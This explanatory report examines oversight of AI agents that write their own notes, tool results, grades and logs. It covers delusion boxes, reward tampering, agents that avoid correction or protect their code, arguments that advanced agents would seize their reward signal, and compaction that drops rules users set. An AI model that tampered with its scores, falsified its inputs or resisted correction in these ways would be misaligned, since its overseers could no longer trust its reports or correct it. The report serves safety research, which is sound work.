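# AI systems that work only in a digital environment and control their own inputs and outputs: what this means for oversight

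## What a closed digital system is, and who controls its channels

A closed digital system is an AI system whose observations and actions all pass through computers inside a set boundary. It has no camera or robot arm. It reads and writes text, numbers and files, and other programs inside the boundary respond to what it writes. When such a system takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes their results, researchers call it an agent. One example is a coding agent that finds a bug in a company's software, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.

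A warehouse robot's camera shows the shelf in front of it, but an agent that works only inside a computer may open a file that it wrote itself a minute ago. Its notes from yesterday, the script that computes its score and the log of its activity may all be stored where its own commands can change them. An overseer (the person who watches the system and can act on what they see, or a tool that does this for a person) therefore has to know where information came from before relying on it.

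### The loop of observation and action

The usual description of an agent is a loop between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent can affect or learn about. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The action changes the state of the environment, which is the condition of every file, running program and clock at that moment. An observation normally covers a tiny part of the state, perhaps one open file out of ten thousand. There may also be a reward signal, which is a number or grade that scores the behaviour and, in training, reinforces it.

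When an agent runs on a language model, its observations are text that a surrounding program adds to the model's input, and its actions are text that the model produces. The program picks out the commands in the model's output, runs them and adds the results to the model's input.

In symbols, number the steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ and write $s_t$ for the state, $o_t$ for the observation, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward. Leaving out randomness,

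$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to step $t$, and the policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns this history into an action (in practice, the trained model). $O$ determines what the agent observes, $R$ determines its score, and $T$ determines how the world inside the boundary changes.

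Textbook treatments mostly take $O$ and $R$ as given, out of the agent's reach. On a computer, both are programs, and each has a location. It helps to split the state in two, $s_t = (w_t, c_t)$, where $w_t$ is the work itself (code, data, results) and $c_t$ is the set-up of the channels: which file feeds the observation, which script computes the grade, what the logging software keeps. An overseer also needs a function of their own, $V$, for what they get to see:

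$$o_t = O(w_t; c_t), \qquad r_t = R(w_t, a_t; c_t), \qquad v_t = V(w_t, a_t; c_t).$$

An action changes the whole state, so it can change $w_{t+1}$ and, unless somebody has locked it, $c_{t+1}$. If the agent can reset $O$ through its actions, it has something close to what theorists call a delusion box, a device that replaces its observations with signals it chooses. If it can reset $R$, it can earn a high grade in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. If it can reset $V$, what the overseer sees of the system depends on the system's own actions. Full control would mean that the agent can set every part of $c_t$ to any value and nobody else can set any of it.

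Control engineers use "closed" in a different sense, and *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies their terms to AI. An open-loop system carries out a plan and cannot change it in response to results, while a closed-loop system takes its outputs back as inputs. A self-driving car is closed-loop, but it is not a closed digital system. A script that prints a fixed list on an isolated machine stays within its boundary but has no feedback.

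A reader of that essay proposed a stricter test, in which the loop closes only when the system receives some evaluation of its output, not just the output itself. By this test, an agent that reads a score and adjusts is closed-loop, but a chatbot that rereads its own last paragraph is not. The stricter test seems right for this report, because an agent with no measure of success in its input has no basis for correcting its behaviour. According to the essay, a model can also look open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another, because its parameters never change but its stored memory does, and its behaviour changes with that memory.

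Feedback alone is not alarming. According to the same discussion, factories have run neural networks in closed loops since the mid-1990s, with upper and lower limits on how far and how fast the controller may adjust anything. Those loops are tolerable, plausibly because engineers set the limits and the controller cannot rewrite them.

### Six channels and three questions

A channel is any route by which information enters the system, leaves it or is stored for it. A working agent has at least six: its instructions, the results its tools return, the notes it stores for later, its grades, its outputs and the records of its activity. The same three questions apply to each channel: who can write it (decide what it carries), who can read it, and who can cut it (stop the flow)? For an ordinary coding or research agent on a company's servers, the answers are roughly as follows.

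| Channel | Who can write it | Who can read it | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The person who sets the task; sometimes another program or agent | The agent and the operator | The operator |
| Tool results | The tools, plus whoever wrote the files and code they run on, often the agent | The agent; the operator if the software saves them | The operator, by withdrawing the tool; the agent, by not calling it |
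| Stored notes | The agent; anyone else with access to the file | The agent in later sessions; the operator | Both |
| Grades | The developer's scoring program, or a model that does the scoring; the agent, where it can edit the tests | The developer and the training process; sometimes the agent | The developer |
| Outputs | The agent | The recipient, and any monitor in between | The operator, or a monitor that blocks an action before it runs |
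| Records | The logging software; the agent, for the parts that are its own text | The operator and anyone the operator admits | Whoever administers the servers |

The row for tool results is the easiest to misread. A test result is evidence from outside the agent if the agent had no hand in producing it, but when the agent wrote the code and the test, the result is partly the agent's own output. Records are mixed in a similar way. A server log lists the commands that the logging software recorded, while the model itself writes the reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), even though both are stored in the same archive.

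People can supervise a channel without writing to it, as long as they can read it reliably and someone can shut it off. An agent could write nearly all of its own notes and tool results and still be under supervision, provided the records show what happened and the operator can stop the agent. The order in which the agent gains write access therefore matters. Oversight is only slightly weaker when the agent can write its own notes, as long as people can still read them. If the agent can write to the records, everything else becomes harder to read reliably.

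### Oversight, control and containment

So far, "control" has meant something an agent might have over a file. Laws and company policies also use the word for something people have over an AI system, often interchangeably with "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two terms and proposed a distinction. Control is operational, and is used before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to do better.

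They borrow from the management literature a description of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The table's "write" and "cut" columns record more or less that capacity, so both uses of "control" refer to the same capacity, held by different parties.

Oversight is watching and reviewing a system so that people can correct it, rather than directing each action. For a closed digital system, the link between oversight and control matters most. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent problems must be backed by some form of control. An alarm that flags odd behaviour prevents nothing unless a person can then step in. An overseer who can read every channel but cut none of them can only record what went wrong.

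Control requires either limits set in advance on what the system may do or a person judging its actions in real time. The paper casts doubt on both for general-purpose AI. Setting limits in advance requires a known system and a bounded range of situations. Engineers have both for a fuel injector but not for an agent that can write arbitrary programs. Real-time judgement requires a person who is quick enough and understands enough. Otherwise, the human in the loop gives only formal approval to an automated process.

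Containment is narrower than either. It means keeping a system's effects inside a set boundary, usually with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a program runs with limited access to anything else. Containment can fail. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Oversight can also fail while containment holds, because a boundary that lets nothing out doesn't make the files inside it accurate.

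### A system in a box, and a system that holds its own channels

Older writing on AI safety often discussed the "AI box", a thought experiment in which people run a powerful AI system on an isolated computer and restrict its inputs and outputs. They choose the questions, read the answers and can shut the system down. Sceptics doubted that the box would contain a very capable system, and everyone agreed that boxing makes a system less useful, though the loss is smallest if it only has to answer questions. In this setup people control the channels, and the worry is that the system will escape.

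An agent that sets its own channels poses a different problem, one that can arise without the agent escaping. The system writes its own notes, generates the data it later reads, runs the tests that grade it and records what it did. Even if people have contained it well, they see its behavior through information that it helped produce.

Isolation limits what crosses a system's boundary but doesn't determine who controls its channels, though the two are easily confused because both involve a sealed machine. A chatbot with filtered web access isn't fully isolated, yet its operator may control every channel. A research agent on servers with no network connection is isolated, but may control its own channels. Isolation can make that control somewhat harder to oversee, because it removes outside sources that anyone could use to check the system's files.

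Nobody has built a system with full control over its inputs, and full control is only a limiting case because, in the notation above, some parts of $c_t$ always lie beyond the reach of any action. The hardware and electricity come from outside, somebody set the original task or started the process that set it, and somebody trained the model on data it did not choose. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* similarly argues that no system is truly open-loop, because a machine in the physical world can never guarantee that its outputs do not leak back into its inputs. Real agents fall between these two extremes, at a different point for each channel. Today's agents have nearly full write access to their notes, a large share of control over tool results, and a smaller, more accidental share over grades and records. Instructions still come mainly from people.

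Some of these means of control are more useful to an overseer than others. Cutting the electricity stops everything, including the work people wanted, and someone first has to notice a reason to do it. The original task constrains an agent only as far as its later steps still follow from that task.

### A research agent on isolated servers

Suppose a company wants to speed up its training program, the software that turns data into an AI model. A researcher copies the program to a group of servers with no outside connection and tells an agent to cut the running time without making the trained model worse. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the timing, writes a line in its notes and tries something else. By morning it has done this sixty times, and it reports that the program runs four times as fast.

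The grade is a ratio, $S = T_{\text{old}} / T_{\text{new}}$. For example, if the old version takes forty minutes and the new one takes ten, $S = 4$. The state is everything on the servers, the observations are mostly timings and error messages, and the actions are edits and commands. If the company also uses the run for training, $S$ is the reward signal.

| Channel | What it is here | Who can write it | Who can read it | Who can cut it |
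|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task file | The researcher | The researcher and the agent | The researcher |
| Tool results | Timings and error messages | The agent in part, since its code prints them | The agent; the researcher if she opens the output files | The researcher; the agent |
| Stored notes | A running file of what worked | The agent | Both | Both |
| Grades | The script that computes $S$ | The researcher; also the agent, if the script sits in a folder it can edit | Both | The researcher |
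| Outputs | The new code and a one-page report | The agent | The researcher | The researcher, by not adopting the code |
| Records | The server log and the reasoning trace | The logging software for the log; the agent for the trace | The researcher and the administrator | The administrator |

A night's work could end in $S = 4$ because the agent found a better way to move data through the processors. The same result could also occur because the timed run skips three quarters of the data and the check on the model's quality is too coarse to show the damage. In either case, the timing, the score, the notes and the report could all agree. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they were independent, but all four depend on the agent's code. An agent that keeps whatever lowers the measured time could reach the second result by trial and error, without any deceit.

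To fix this, the researcher can run the old and new code side by side on another machine, using a clock, a dataset and a quality test that the agent never had permission to modify. She then controls the tool results and the grade herself. Here the check takes fifty minutes of computing. A program whose full run takes six weeks would need far more, and she would be tempted to trust the agent's shorter test.

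Whether to count the scoring script as part of the agent's system or as part of its oversight is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with human quality control, which a manager can describe either as a machine with a separate inspector or as one system that includes a person. They say either description is legitimate as long as the manager states how the supervision works. But an unstated assumption in this example is that the line cannot rewrite the inspector's checklist. If the agent can edit the scoring script, the script is not an independent check under either description.

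### Why the case is practical now

Tasks like this one already appear in tests of AI systems. Understanding AI describes a problem from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the goal is to speed up a trade simulator while keeping all its functions intact. Human programmers needed about eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least sixteen hours on METR's scale, near the top of what METR could then measure. The same essay divides building an advanced model into engineering and research, and making a training program faster falls under engineering.

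Anthropic has also measured how much of this work its models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype index of AI-led research and measurements of agent oversight and computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work is at the level of collaboration or above. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

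The index defines "leads" using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI system does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic reports that none of the measured areas of its research are at AL5. In terms of channels, moving from AL4 to AL5 largely means that control of the instructions passes from a person to the system. The research agent described above is at AL4.

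The figure has large caveats, including several from Anthropic itself. The company built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages, and it measures who does the work, not who can edit the grading script. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two weaknesses that the company acknowledges: developers have no standard method for such measurements, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The second is the research agent's problem at company scale, because the same kind of system does the work and grades it. Anthropic also expects the numbers would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down.

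There is little outside confirmation so far. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain.

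## Why an agent may prefer inputs it produces itself

The research agent that skipped three quarters of its data reached a false score by trial and error, and it did not need to know that it had input and output channels. Theorists have studied a more deliberate case, in which an agent knows it can overwrite what it observes and calculates whether to do so. Such an agent "prefers" an action only in the sense that it ranks that action highest by a formula, and under several natural formulas the highest-ranked action is to replace its own inputs.

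Writers on AI call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats soon kept pressing the button and forgot to eat or sleep. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, so an agent that can write to its own reward signal has the equivalent of the rats' electrode. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

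### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world the designers care about, and at each step it puts out an observation $o^e_t$. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, a function $d: O \to O$ that turns one observation into another, so that the agent receives

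$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses $d_t$ because each of its actions includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action that affects the inner environment. At the start, the box runs the identity function, so it changes nothing. If the research agent had such a box, a true timing of forty minutes would at first reach it as forty minutes. After the agent reprogrammed the box once, the timing would reach it as ten minutes, whatever the code did.

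A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of the observation, as a number between 0 and 1. The box can therefore supply a reward of 1 at every step. But the agent does not know for certain that its world contains a box, and an attempt to use one that isn't there might earn nothing. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence and $r$ the average reward it would earn honestly in a world with a box. Then

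$$V_{\text{use}} \ge P \cdot 1, \qquad V_{\text{not}} \le rP + (1 - P) \cdot 1.$$

The right-hand bound is generous to honesty, since it lets the agent earn a perfect 1 in any world without a box. Even so, using the box is the better choice once $P > rP + 1 - P$, which rearranges to $P(2 - r) > 1$, or

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly has to be about 91% sure of the box, while one that earns nothing has to be only 50% sure.

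Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent uses the box by this point at the latest, and it may well do so earlier. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not there is a box, the agent does better by using the box once $P$ passes 0.6. The exact threshold matters little, because it is below 1 for any agent that earns less than the maximum, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. A robot might need a long time to discover that it can interfere with its own camera, but an agent on a server can often discover that it can change its inputs by checking which files it has permission to edit.

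### Which agents use the box

Ring and Orseau compare four types of agent that differ in what they count as success. Three of them use the box, so the result isn't limited to agents that maximize reward.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations match some goal, and each extra step halves the value. The box can produce the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal. If that string has length $|o^+|$ and achieving the goal for real takes $l$ actions, the agent will use the box at the latest once $P > 2^{|o^+| - l}$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the box working. If the real task takes ten steps and three observations are enough to fake it, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. So an agent with an explicit goal can be quicker to delude itself than one with a reward signal, if its designers defined the goal by what the agent sees.

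The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation. It makes errors when predicting the real world, so it programs the box to give it observations it can always predict.

A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, may try the box to find out how it works but will not use it constantly. The agent starts with a large set of candidate environments, each with a prior probability, and its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total probability of the candidates that still fit its history $h$. It gains utility by ruling out candidates, which only observations it could not have foreseen can do. The box returns whatever the agent programmed, so its output does not help the agent distinguish one world with a box from another. To learn more, the agent has to let the inner environment's observations through.

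Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealised version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, which seems a stretch. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, while people want agents for all sorts of work. An agent that values only surprise would be of little use to a company that needs its invoices paid.

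To use the box, the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, which blinds them, but the reward-maximiser can overwrite its reward and leave everything else alone. This difference matters for oversight because the reward-maximiser can still reason and receive information about the world. Ring and Orseau note that this makes the usual comparison with drug addiction misleading.

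### Changing the score, or what the score is based on

The delusion box treats all inputs as one stream. On a computer, however, the program that computes the grade and the data it reads can sit in different files with different permissions, so it helps to treat them separately. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function when it inappropriately influences the scoring rule, either by changing the code or by interfering with the feedback that trains it. It tampers with the reward function's input when it leaves the rule unchanged but feeds it inaccurate information.

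The running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. In one version, two tiles hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and each setting flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on its tile. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and the agent can correct them by visiting another tile that represents the user. An optimal reward-maximiser instead sets both values to $+1$ and gathers both rocks and diamonds in the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is $-1$.

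In the other version, the rule is correct, but the agent and the scoring program get a view of only four nearby tiles. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped over parts of a camera lens. It scores highest by filling the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where the scoring program counts them.

Everitt and colleagues analyse both cases with causal influence diagrams. These are drawings in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path

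$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2,$$

where the action $A_1$ changes the state of the world $S_2$, and the state determines the reward $R_2$. If the agent can reach the settings of the scoring rule, $\Theta^R_2$, the drawing has an extra path, $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, which need not pass through any rock or diamond. For input tampering the extra path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta^O_2$ stands for how observations relate to the world and $O_2$ for the observation itself. A missing path proves that the agent has no incentive of that kind. A path that is present shows only that there may be one, because an arrow says that one thing can affect another and not that it does.

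The research agent would be tampering with the reward function if it edited the script that computes $S$, and with that function's input if it printed a false timing. Skipping three quarters of the data is plausibly neither, because the script and the clock both work as designed. The quality check is so coarse that it rewards something nobody wanted. Everitt and colleagues treat this as gaming a badly specified reward, and none of their remedies is meant to fix it.

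They also point out that an agent has a reason not to tamper with its inputs when it shares one observation with the scoring program, because faking that observation deprives the agent of information it needs for its next decision. A digital system can easily lose this safeguard. If the agent and the scorer read from different sources, the agent can falsify what the scorer reads and keep an accurate view for itself. This is common on a server, where the scorer reads a results file and the agent can read anything it has access to.

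### The proposed remedies

Hibbard starts from how people avoid the problem. His dogs are out of sight and he hears nothing, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He evaluates his mental model of the dogs, not his current view of an empty room. An agent could do the same in two steps. It first infers the model $q_0$ that best explains its history, weighing how well each candidate $q$ fits against its prior probability:

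$$q_0 = \operatorname{argmax}_q \, P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

It then computes utility from the states $z$ that this model implies:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

The history $h$ includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent programs a box to show happy dogs, an accurate model includes that action, so its estimate of how happy the real dogs are does not rise.

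This approach requires designers to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as a description or pictures of a person, that the agent later matches to something in the model. This works only if designers know a fair amount about the environment beforehand, and the match can fail. He demonstrates the approach with two examples but does not prove in general that agents built this way never delude themselves. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that the agent's model must be accurate, but thinks that inaccurate models would cause simpler disasters before wireheading became a problem, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

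Everitt and colleagues extend this idea to belief-based rewards, where the scoring program reads the agent's internal estimate of the world instead of its raw observations. The scoring program must then interpret that estimate correctly. Suppose one version of the agent stores "90% sure of state 1" as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and a retrained version stores it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A scoring program built for the old version would now reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Interpreting beliefs correctly is especially demanding when the agent is a large neural network. The observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the task is done. In the diamond world they do, because the agent can clear its view again.

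A utility function is hard to write down for a goal like "make people happy", so *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) has the agent learn it from rewards. This alone doesn't stop the agent from preferring rewards it produces itself. In the paper's chess example, the agent considers two utility functions. Losing is worth $-1$ under the true one, to which the agent gives probability 2/3, and $+1$ under the other, to which it gives probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. It would then treat the reward it produced as proof that the second function, which is easier to satisfy, is correct. The plan therefore has a value of 1, and the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

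Their fix restricts which actions the agent may take. It keeps two sets of beliefs: $B(r \mid s)$, the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that the true utility of that state is $r$. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

Fixing the sensor at 1 breaks the rule because the agent is then certain to observe 1 but far from certain that losing deserves it. Under permitted actions, losing has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy model with twenty states, in which the ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule permitted the restricted agent to choose only states with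 an unfalsified signal.

The proof holds only if the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the signal is honest, and how to build such beliefs robustly is an open question. It covers a single action followed by a single reward, whereas the research agent took sixty rounds. It also assumes that the signal stays honest unless the agent deliberately corrupts it, so it does not cover cases where a third party falsifies the reward.

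Tampering with the scoring rule needs a different remedy, and the details of that remedy affect whether people can still correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues trace one proposal to Schmidhuber, in which the agent judges imagined futures by its current scoring rule. Rewriting the future rule then adds nothing to the agent's current estimate. But an agent that expects to act on its future rule has a reason to keep that rule unchanged. In the diamond world, where the starting rule is wrong, this agent never tampers with the settings, but it avoids the user, never accepts the correction, and goes on gathering rocks. A variant that plans as if its present rule will govern all its later actions neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This result requires that the scoring rule affect the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward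 depend only on the state of the world.

Everitt and colleagues also mention decoupled feedback, in which a person judges hypothetical actions instead of the action the agent actually takes. To see why this could help, suppose an agent chooses between honest work, which deserves an approval of 0.6, and tampering, which deserves 0 but turns any approval given at that step into 1. With ordinary feedback, tampering scores 1 and honest work 0.6, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the person judges an action drawn independently of the one carried out, with both choices equally likely each time. Honest work then gets 0.6 half the time and the corrupted 1 the other half, which averages 0.8. Tampering gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Training now favours honest work, because the false approval goes to both actions equally often. This requires that the agent cannot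 influence which action the person judges and that the tampering does not outlast the step. If approval stayed at 1 permanently, every action would score the same and the agent would learn nothing from the person's judgement.

### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

All these remedies assume that capable agents would otherwise tamper. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an incentive for reinforcement learners to gain arbitrary power so that they can intervene in their own reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a fuller case, beginning with a problem of evidence.

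When people send an agent a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory, and they leave the agent to work out what. At least two hypotheses always fit. In the research agent's case, one is that reward follows the real speed of the program, and the other is that reward follows the number in the score file. Every honest run confirms both. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts, since whatever the agent learns about reward reaches it through the signal. The argument then runs through six premises:

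1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of both.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it brings, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis about the signal.
4. Some test can tell the two hypotheses apart, and the test is cheap whichever of them is true.
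5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why some feat is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to run the test. It makes the signal differ from the actual state of the world, sees that its reward follows the signal, and from then on has reason to secure the signal. The last two premises make this dangerous for people, because an agent that wants its reward to be as safe as possible can always use more resources to protect it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would, under two assumptions, outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

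The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which is more plausible for some kinds of work than others. Cohen allows that an agent which has only ever met chessboards would probably lean strongly towards the intended hypothesis, that the world is a board and winning is rewarded. This is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer simulates chess and a memory cell stores the result. But a research agent on a server works with files all day, and the score is one more file, so the hypothesis about the signal is hardly more complicated than the intended one. Designers can more easily make the fourth premise false. If an agent plans only a few minutes ahead, even a short experiment uses up a large share of the time it plans for. Cohen and colleagues discuss this approach, which they call myopia, along with imitating people and several others, and have concerns about each.

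### The reply that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the assumption, which comes before all six premises, that training by reward produces a system that tries to get reward. He doubts that training normally produces a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway.

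His reason is based on how training works. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the computations that led to a high reward become more likely. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the model need not represent it at all. Someone who trains a model to fix bugs may get a model that fixes bugs without also aiming to increase its reward. If the model never tampered during training, no reward reinforced tampering.

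In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly from rewards and do not have it plan with a learned model of the environment. The essay therefore does not refute Ring and Orseau's result, because their agents choose by computing expected reward and are reward-maximisers by definition. The two sides disagree about which description fits the systems that developers train.

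Cohen has answered with an example about video games. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar games and gets fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out where the points come from in every new game by forming and testing hypotheses about the source of reward. It could then apply this method elsewhere. Turner's defenders reply that people also play for points, without caring about the brain chemistry that reinforced the habit. Cohen thinks the deeper motive does not matter, because an agent that pursues reward for any reason behaves as his argument predicts.

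The case is strongest for agents that see their scores while they work. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training stops before deployment, in which learning from feedback and acting on goals are separate processes, from agents that keep learning, in which the two happen together. The research agent falls somewhere between these. Its parameters stay fixed all night, but it reads $S$ after every attempt and keeps whatever raised it, which looks much like pursuing a score.

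Turner seems right that an agent will not automatically come to prefer inputs it produces itself. His reply is less reassuring about an agent that discovers tampering by chance during training, because by his own account the algorithm would then reinforce whatever computations led to it. An agent that makes thousands of attempts on files it can edit has many chances to discover it. Whether this happens has to be tested in experiments, such as those with language models that grade their own work.

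### Correction through signals the agent can replace

The agent's motive matters less to an overseer because seeking reward and seeking power can both lead it to take control of the reward button. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want this control anyway, to keep people from changing its values in ways it doesn't endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward.

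Suppose an overseer corrects an agent only by sending a grade $g$, and the agent receives $d(g)$. If $d$ always returns 1, the agent behaves the same whether the overseer sends a 0 or a 1, so stricter grading cannot help. Before that point, stricter grading may make the agent more likely to use the box. Harsher grades lower $r$, the reward for honest work, which also lowers $1/(2-r)$, the level of confidence at which the agent is sure to use the box. If stricter grading cuts $r$ from 0.6 to 0.2, this threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

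Changing the agent's code still works, because the code is not a signal that the box can rewrite. But Ring and Orseau consider an agent that always gets full reward from its box unless its code is changed, which would turn it into a "simpleton" with no reward. The best policy for this agent is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The result holds for a special case and an idealised agent, though Ring and Orseau think it has a more general meaning. A shutdown command that arrives as an ordinary message is also an input, so an agent that controls its inputs could replace it too.

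Present-day training leaves people in a better position than this. In the methods Turner discusses, the developer's software takes the grade and changes the model's parameters, and the model cannot control whether it receives the update. It could not block such a correction by replacing its own observations, but it could if it had write access to the stored grade or the tests behind it. Isolating or encrypting the reward process is the most direct safeguard for current systems, though Everitt and colleagues do not expect it to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. With a check on a separate machine, like the researcher's side-by-side run, the overseer learns only that a score was false. To correct the agent, the overseer must also make sure that the training software uses the result of that check instead of the number in the agent's own folder.

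## Notes, tasks and grades that present-day systems write for themselves

A delusion box lets an agent choose its own inputs. Present-day agents also write many of their own inputs, but they do so because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long jobs produce more than that. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines a model's context as the set of tokens (word fragments) it receives when it generates output. Apart from the model's training, nothing outside the context affects what it does next.

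Suppose the research agent works on the training program for a week instead of a night. The researcher's first message tells it to cut the running time, keep all the training data, leave the quality test unchanged and ask before deleting any saved model. By the second morning, timings and error messages have nearly filled the agent's context.

### The summary that replaces the conversation

When the context fills up, most agent software uses compaction, which means it prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the older text and has the model continue from the summary. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the company's servers. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software usually does this once the context is 90–95% full.

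Write $M_k$ for the summary after the $k$-th compaction and $H_k$ for the text produced since the one before. Then

$$M_k = C(M_{k-1}, H_k),$$

where $C$ is the summariser, usually the same model that does the work. The researcher's message appears only in $H_1$. If $M_1$ leaves out the rule about saved models and nobody repeats it, later summaries have no source from which to recover it.

Salle and colleagues measured this loss on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The opening message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex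 omitting an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

An overseer who watched only the scores would have missed most of this. For the two models with the largest contexts, scores barely changed with how often the software compacted the conversation. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule about what not to do often exists only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern with 269 user constraints extracted from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

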